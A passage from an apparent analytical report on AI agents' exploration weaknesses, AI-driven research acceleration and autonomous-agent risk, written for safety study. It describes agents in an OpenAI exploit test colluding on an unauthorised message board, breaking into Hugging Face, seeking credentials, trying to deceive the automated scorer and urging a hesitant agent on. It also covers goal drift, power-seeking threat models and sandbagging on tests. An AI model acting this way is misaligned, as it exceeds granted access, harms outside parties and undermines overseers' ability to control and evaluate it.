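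Another run suggests that exploring for longer is not enough. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the tabular-data question, spent most of its $3,000 budget trying out hypotheses and began testing one at scale only when little was left. It used up the budget in just over two days and also produced a weak negative result.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them already thought runaway self-improvement unlikely in the near future. They also required each agent to submit a paper, which may have led it to present a failure as a finding. The study did not include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Even so, the contrast with engineering is large, since an earlier agent with a similar set-up built and released an iPhone app on its own. Forecasters who treat open-ended research as a longer version of such work probably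 need to lower their estimates, though two papers are too few to show by how much.

### Figures from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies report that agents do a growing share of their research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development at Anthropic, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means AL4 on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would also identify the problem and decide what work to do, but Anthropic found no work at that level.

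By this definition, someone has usually chosen the question before Claude starts to lead, so the index could rise much further without Claude getting any better at choosing what to investigate. The index does show that companies can hand over a lot of research work while people still choose the questions.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports similar results. OpenAI's agents succeed more often than they did in January, but over half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI doesn't say how many interventions were changes of direction rather than small corrections. Either way, the success rate overstates what the agents would achieve alone. Very little of the text the agents produce is high-level planning, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a decision to drop a project takes far fewer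 words than a program does.

Agents seem to be doing better at troubleshooting. OpenAI staff say that agents are very good at fixing problems with internal research systems, and one team stopped holding help sessions as attendance fell. The company knows these systems well, so this success is weaker evidence that agents can diagnose an unfamiliar one.

Models also seem to be getting better at choosing what to do next. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and choosing well at one point in a project is easier than keeping a whole project on course.

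Research can speed up while people still do most of the exploring. METR (2026) made this point in a review of an Anthropic risk report, saying the report had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR later examined Anthropic's progress from the inside, according to *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular. On Anthropic's own index, its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, mainly as an assistant.

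That estimate is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and Anthropic left most of the evidence that METR considered most useful out of the public version. But the estimate measures the whole company's progress, which already reflects any time lost to poor exploration, so a forecaster who starts from it shouldn't also apply the formula for lagging work. The formula suits partial measures, such as the roughly eightfold rise since 2024 in the code each Anthropic engineer merges per day.

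### Whether AI research can feed itself

The largest forecasts depend on a feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would lead to self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power. They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate roughly that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

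The researchers estimate that each point gained so far has made engineers about 9% faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as fast, which is about what 9% a point compounds to over 16 points. The researchers think the fourfold figure is an overestimate, but that the gain per point is rising.

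Gains of 15% per point would have compounded to about ninefold. The table above shows why exploration could matter. If exploration takes a fifth of research time and AI doesn't speed it up, research as a whole can never become more than five times faster. If AI doubles the speed of exploration, that limit rises to ten times, just above the required ninefold gain. The one-fifth share is invented and the 15% threshold rests on uncertain estimates, so this shows only that a modest change in exploration speed could decide whether the condition is met.

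But the loop may not need much open-ended exploration. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. It is often easy to check whether a change improves an algorithm, so an agent can try many changes and keep those that raise the score. Progress in narrow capabilities could then accelerate even while agents remained poor at research whose success is harder to measure.

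Such progress may also stall. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only the second. Making that stage ten times cheaper reduces the total cost by 45%, and even making it free would reduce the total by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind and note that agents may soon run out of easy improvements. Improving the first stage could require the kind of exploration that agents do badly.

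### Many agents in place of one good explorer

Companies might compensate for agents that explore poorly by running more of them. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the agents as a layer that does bounded tasks in parallel while people decide what needs doing.

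If 20 agents each have an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, at least one succeeds 88% of the time. But suppose the agents average 10% because they have a 50% chance on a fifth of problems and no chance on the rest. Twenty agents then solve almost all of the first group and none of the second, or about 20% of all problems. Adding more agents barely raises that total, because they all miss the same solutions.

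Copies of one model are likely to share such blind spots. Molinaro and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same model explored in much the same way. Even models from different companies may fail alike. On the tabular-data question, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both ran tests that were too small and ended with a negative result, although GPT-5.6 Sol worked as a team of agents. This is only one question, but it suggests that extra agents may not count as independent attempts.

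Giving each agent a different starting point can make the attempts more independent. Separate short runs helped on TreeSearch largely because they provided fresh starts. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could have made fresh starts themselves by creating helpers that had no information about the failing approach, but they rarely used helpers this way. A person or a simple program could assign the starting points instead, if the promising ones are known in advance.

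Parallel attempts also need a reliable way to recognise success. If 10% of attempts are good, and a checker accepts all of them but also accepts 10% of the bad ones, only about 53% of the accepted results will be good, however many agents take part. Optimisation problems largely avoid this difficulty because their scores identify the best attempt, but open-ended research has no such score. The AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study correctly rejected every draft, but none of the drafts was good, so the study doesn't show whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one.

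Sharing computing power also limits what agents can learn from experiments. If four agents divide a fixed amount of compute equally, each can run a quarter as many trials, which doubles the standard error of its results. Agents that already reject good ideas after small tests would then reject more of them. A single good explorer can start with small tests and then use most of the compute on the idea that looks best. Agents working in parallel can do the same only if they share results, and an early mistake by one of them may then mislead the rest.

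Human attention may limit how much agents get done before computing power does. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Probably nobody is at the keyboard for some of that time. But if the staff are already giving all the attention they can, doubling the number of agents would raise the waiting share to about 90% and get no more work done.

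## What the deficit implies for the risks of autonomous agents

Poor exploration can stop an agent from carrying out a harmful plan, but it can also cause harm by making the agent act before checking the facts. Whether the deficit makes agents safer therefore depends on the kind of harm.

### What each threat requires

Long-term power-seeking depends heavily on exploration. An AI system with a distant goal might gather money, computing power or influence because these help with almost any goal. Everitt and colleagues cite Steve Omohundro's work on such subgoals and Joe Carlsmith's on power-seeking, and regard excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for an AI to pursue a longer-term goal by unsafe or unethical means.

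The agent would also have to find out who supervises it, which systems it can reach and what happens when someone notices what it is doing. Little of this is in its training data, and the agent won't discover it by repeating whatever worked first. Gathering resources, like exploring, takes effort now and brings benefits only later, so an agent that expects everything to end with its current task has little reason to do either.

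Misuse requires less from the agent, because the person directing it can do much of the exploring. A user can choose the aim, notice that an approach is failing and start again. Fresh starts and lists of untried options helped models in the earlier experiments, and a knowledgeable user could supply both. Poor exploration is a bigger obstacle for a novice, because a novice depends on the agent to discover things neither of them knows.

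Accidents can come from too little exploration. Suppose an agent is freeing up disk space and finds a folder that looks unused. Deleting it saves 20 minutes of work, but if someone still needs it, which has probability p, deleting it costs 10,000 minutes. A two-minute check would settle the question. Compared with deleting the folder at once, checking first gains an average of

$$10{,}000p - 2$$

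minutes, so it is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.02%. An agent that only compares deleting the folder with leaving it alone will delete it whenever p is below about 0.2%. At p = 0.1%, it saves two minutes by not checking and loses an average of ten. A wrong choice on the two-button machine costs a tenth of a coin on average, so bandit scores are a poor guide to how much harm the same habit can do here.

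More exploration can also cause accidents if the agent experiments on a system that people depend on. For example, an agent can safely check whether a folder is in use by reading its access log, but not by deleting the folder and waiting for complaints.

### How far each explanation protects against each threat

| Threat | Weak pursuit | Mistaken assumptions | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term power-seeking | Lowers the risk if the weakness extends to other goals and survives training | Lowers the risk only until the agent learns the facts | Lowers the risk until training supplies the skill |
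| Misuse | Little protection, since the user can keep pushing the agent | Little protection, since the user can state the facts | Some protection, mainly against users with little knowledge |
| Accidents | Raises the risk, because the agent skips checks it could make | Raises the risk when the agent wrongly thinks it knows enough | Raises the risk, because the agent checks the wrong things |

Weak pursuit is the most reassuring explanation in the first row, but only if the weakness extends to goals acquired in training. The consistency that Everitt and colleagues found was only across goals set in prompts.

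The weakness also has to survive further training if it is to keep limiting risk, and developers have a commercial reason to remove it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a measure of goal-directedness could serve as a training target for more autonomous agents, as well as a warning sign. They also point out that some restraint is desirable. For example, an agent that is trying to make money should not commit fraud. Training that rewards only results could remove this restraint along with the weakness.

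If mistaken assumptions cause the deficit, a prompt could remove the protection it provides without anyone intending harm. An operator might tell an agent, for a legitimate task, that it has a week and a large budget. The agent would then have a reason to explore more thoroughly in pursuit of whatever goals it has. But stating such facts had little effect on Gemini 1.5 Pro in the purchasing test, so a prompt may not always be enough.

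An inability to explore gives the broadest protection while it lasts, but the recent ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that it may not last long. It may also vary by setting. A model that can't find the most informative chemical recipe may still be good at exploring a computer system, a more familiar setting for agents trained to write and run code.

### Goal drift in simulated trading

A long-term plan also requires an agent to keep its goal while it does other things. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* with four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model managed a portfolio in a simulated stock market, and its goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The two goals required different purchases.

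In one set-up, the model received emails and news articles over 30 simulated quarters that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The researchers measured drift as

$$D = \max(0,\ \varphi_b - \varphi_e)$$

where φ_b is the share of its budget that the model invested in line with its goal in a run without pressure, and φ_e the share in a run with pressure. A model that went from 80% to 60% would score 0.2. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs.

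When the prompt simply stated the goal, the final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. When a stronger prompt told the model that the stated goal was its only one and that it should ignore the other, drift fell significantly for every model and both goals.

The drift under the plain prompt isn't clear evidence of weak goal pursuit, since a human manager might also respond to repeated emails from clients. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train into their models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from profit, with scores above 0.9. They may have been responding to other goals they had learned.

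A harder set-up tested whether the models could return to a goal after a detour. The main goal was low emissions, but the prompt told the model to pursue profit first, as a means to that goal, for between 2 and 64 quarters. The model then had ten quarters to switch back. Failing to switch would be an early sign of a danger that Arike and colleagues call intrinsification, in which an AI system comes to treat a means such as money or power as a permanent goal.

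Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched its purchases back in all 240 runs. But after the longest detour, with pressure added, it kept many of the shares it should have sold and scored 0.72 on a separate measure of drift through inaction. The other models drifted more as the detour grew longer, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. All of these runs used the stronger prompt.

The models seem to have drifted partly because they copied their own past behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced only the model's past actions with random strings, drift grew with the number of these examples. Drift no longer tended to increase with the length of the detour when they emptied the record afterwards but left the shares in place.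 They consider the evidence for copying only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

Copying would make a long harmful plan harder to carry out, because such a plan requires an agent to change course at the right times. But it would also make an agent slower to stop a harmful activity when its instructions change. When GPT-4o mini drifted, it kept working toward a goal it should have dropped.

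These results may be weak evidence about current models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well on the test that Arike and colleagues advise against using it to compare future leading models. Like Everitt and colleagues, they tested only goals given in prompts.

### The planning overhang

Even if all of today's models lacked persistence, that would be weak evidence about later systems. Many early discussions of AI risk assumed that agents would pursue goals from the start and gradually become more capable. In that case, people would see agents misbehave while the agents were still bad at planning. Language models have instead become good at planning and forecasting before becoming persistent agents.

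According to the planning-overhang argument, it is more dangerous for planning ability to develop before persistence than after it. Once someone builds an agent that pursues goals persistently, it can use all the planning ability that already exists, so there may be no period in which persistent agents are too weak to do much harm. On this view, the fact that good planners have not caused serious harm shows only that they lacked persistence. The name comes from "hardware overhang", a stock of computing power that a new algorithm could use at once.

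GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it had better memory. This is a small example of an overhang, because the model already had the ability and a change in the surrounding software made it usable.

The best rebuttal is that planning requires facts as well as skill, and in an unfamiliar environment the agent has to collect those facts itself. If neither the agent nor the models it consults can identify what to look for, its plans will rest on guesses. A persistent agent could therefore borrow existing planning ability but not an ability to explore that no model yet has. Developers are also adding persistence gradually, to the same models that do the planning, so people can see milder failures before more serious ones.

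This makes a sudden jump less likely, but gradual change gives a useful warning only if people recognise it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team at the company saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May 2026. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not recognise the significance of the earlier sighting. Within a week, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

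### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit specified weaknesses in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

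Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and that some turned to riskier strategies as they spent more effort.

Most of the agents already had the answer that the test asked for, because they had found a shortcut. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Its AI assistants labelled the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

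| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, and the motives are hard to separate because most of the agents had both. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and expect that some errors remain in their analysis.

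The agents assumed that the scorer included the extra check because they had read about it in a paper on the test. OpenAI's version didn't include it, so the attack did nothing to improve their scores. Better-chosen exploration could prevent this kind of accident, in which agents do something very damaging based on an assumption they never confirmed. A mistaken assumption can therefore make agents explore more as well as less.

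### Information-seeking outside the laboratory

METR describes many experiments in which an agent risked failing its own task so that others could learn from the result. These agents gave up expected reward for information, which language models often failed to do in the search and bandit tests. An agent near the end of its budget has little use for new information, but if it shares what it finds, agents with many choices left can use it.

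The agents did not always explore well. They confidently predicted when their machines would restart based on only a few earlier cases, and some rushed their plans because of a forecast that turned out to be wrong. This resembles the overreaction to new results in the chemistry experiments. Agents also crashed their own machines in several experiments. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

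Large numbers of agents can make up for such weaknesses. If each of 20,000 agents has an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding a way past a restriction, there is an 86% chance that at least one succeeds. Once it shares the discovery, the others can use it without exploring. Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so the true chance could be lower. But low exploration by the average agent gives little protection when one discovery is enough. In the July attack, hundreds of agents joined after one found a way to extract data and another confirmed that it worked.

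The incident is difficult to classify as power-seeking, misuse or an accident. No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and in the cases METR saw, agents that wanted to falsify their records were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent was mapping out what it could do. The mapping fits METR's account, but METR also found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended or exceeded their permissions.

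Some agents refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. One agent stopped because it thought an action would be wrong, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. OpenAI believes that unauthorised communication began when agents generalised from training to work in groups. It also found that the agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from each other.

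The agents caused serious harm without a malicious user or a goal lasting years. They pursued a short-term goal persistently and shared what they learned. Some of their behaviour resembled the early steps of power-seeking. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and instead sought access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is close to the drift that Arike and colleagues tried to measure, from pursuing a goal to pursuing a means to it, although the agents' behaviour lasted only days and was clearly connected to passing the test.

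The incident is strong evidence that developers can't rely on weak pursuit to limit risk in every model. It also shows how training can change this trait. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Exploration that helps an agent earn reward can thus become more common even when developers don't want it.

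The setting also made a large difference. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and system prompt used in ChatGPT. This is good evidence that safeguards can restrain such behaviour, though OpenAI ran the test on its own models. The incident involved reduced safeguards, unusually large budgets and mostly one unreleased model, so its rates don't apply to ordinary products. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, still called it "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence.

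### Why tests can understate what agents can do

OpenAI runs evaluations such as ExploitGym partly to decide which safeguards a model needs. An agent given an impossible task would count as unsuccessful even if it broke into a real company while attempting it. A low score can therefore hide abilities the test was not designed to measure.

Poor exploration can hide the abilities a test is meant to measure. Suppose an agent has to discover a fact and then act on it. If it finds the fact in 20% of runs and then succeeds 90% of the time, it passes 18% of runs. If a hint or a better record of past attempts raises the discovery rate to 80%, it passes 72%, although it is no better at acting on the fact. A developer that required stronger safeguards above a 50% pass rate would require them in the second case but not the first. The skipped readings in Everitt and colleagues' block-stacking tasks were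 a mild version of this problem.

Testing agents one at a time can also understate what they can do together. METR believes the agents on the message board reached milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. METR ran no experiments to measure how hard these milestones were, so the size of the group's advantage is uncertain.

Small tests can also miss rare behaviour. If an agent makes a dangerous discovery in one of every 1,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that a test of 100 runs will include none. A million runs after release would include about 1,000 such discoveries. Larger tests would help, but a developer can rarely test a model as often as its customers will use it.

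Testers can bring out more exploration by giving agents larger budgets, lasting memory, an instruction to explore or the chance to work in groups. The right amount of help depends on the threat. A test for misuse should include the suggestions that a knowledgeable user would give in a real case. If a test of what an agent can do alone includes a list of promising options, the score partly measures the skill of whoever wrote the list. Even generous help might not reveal a model's full ability if the model deliberately underperforms.
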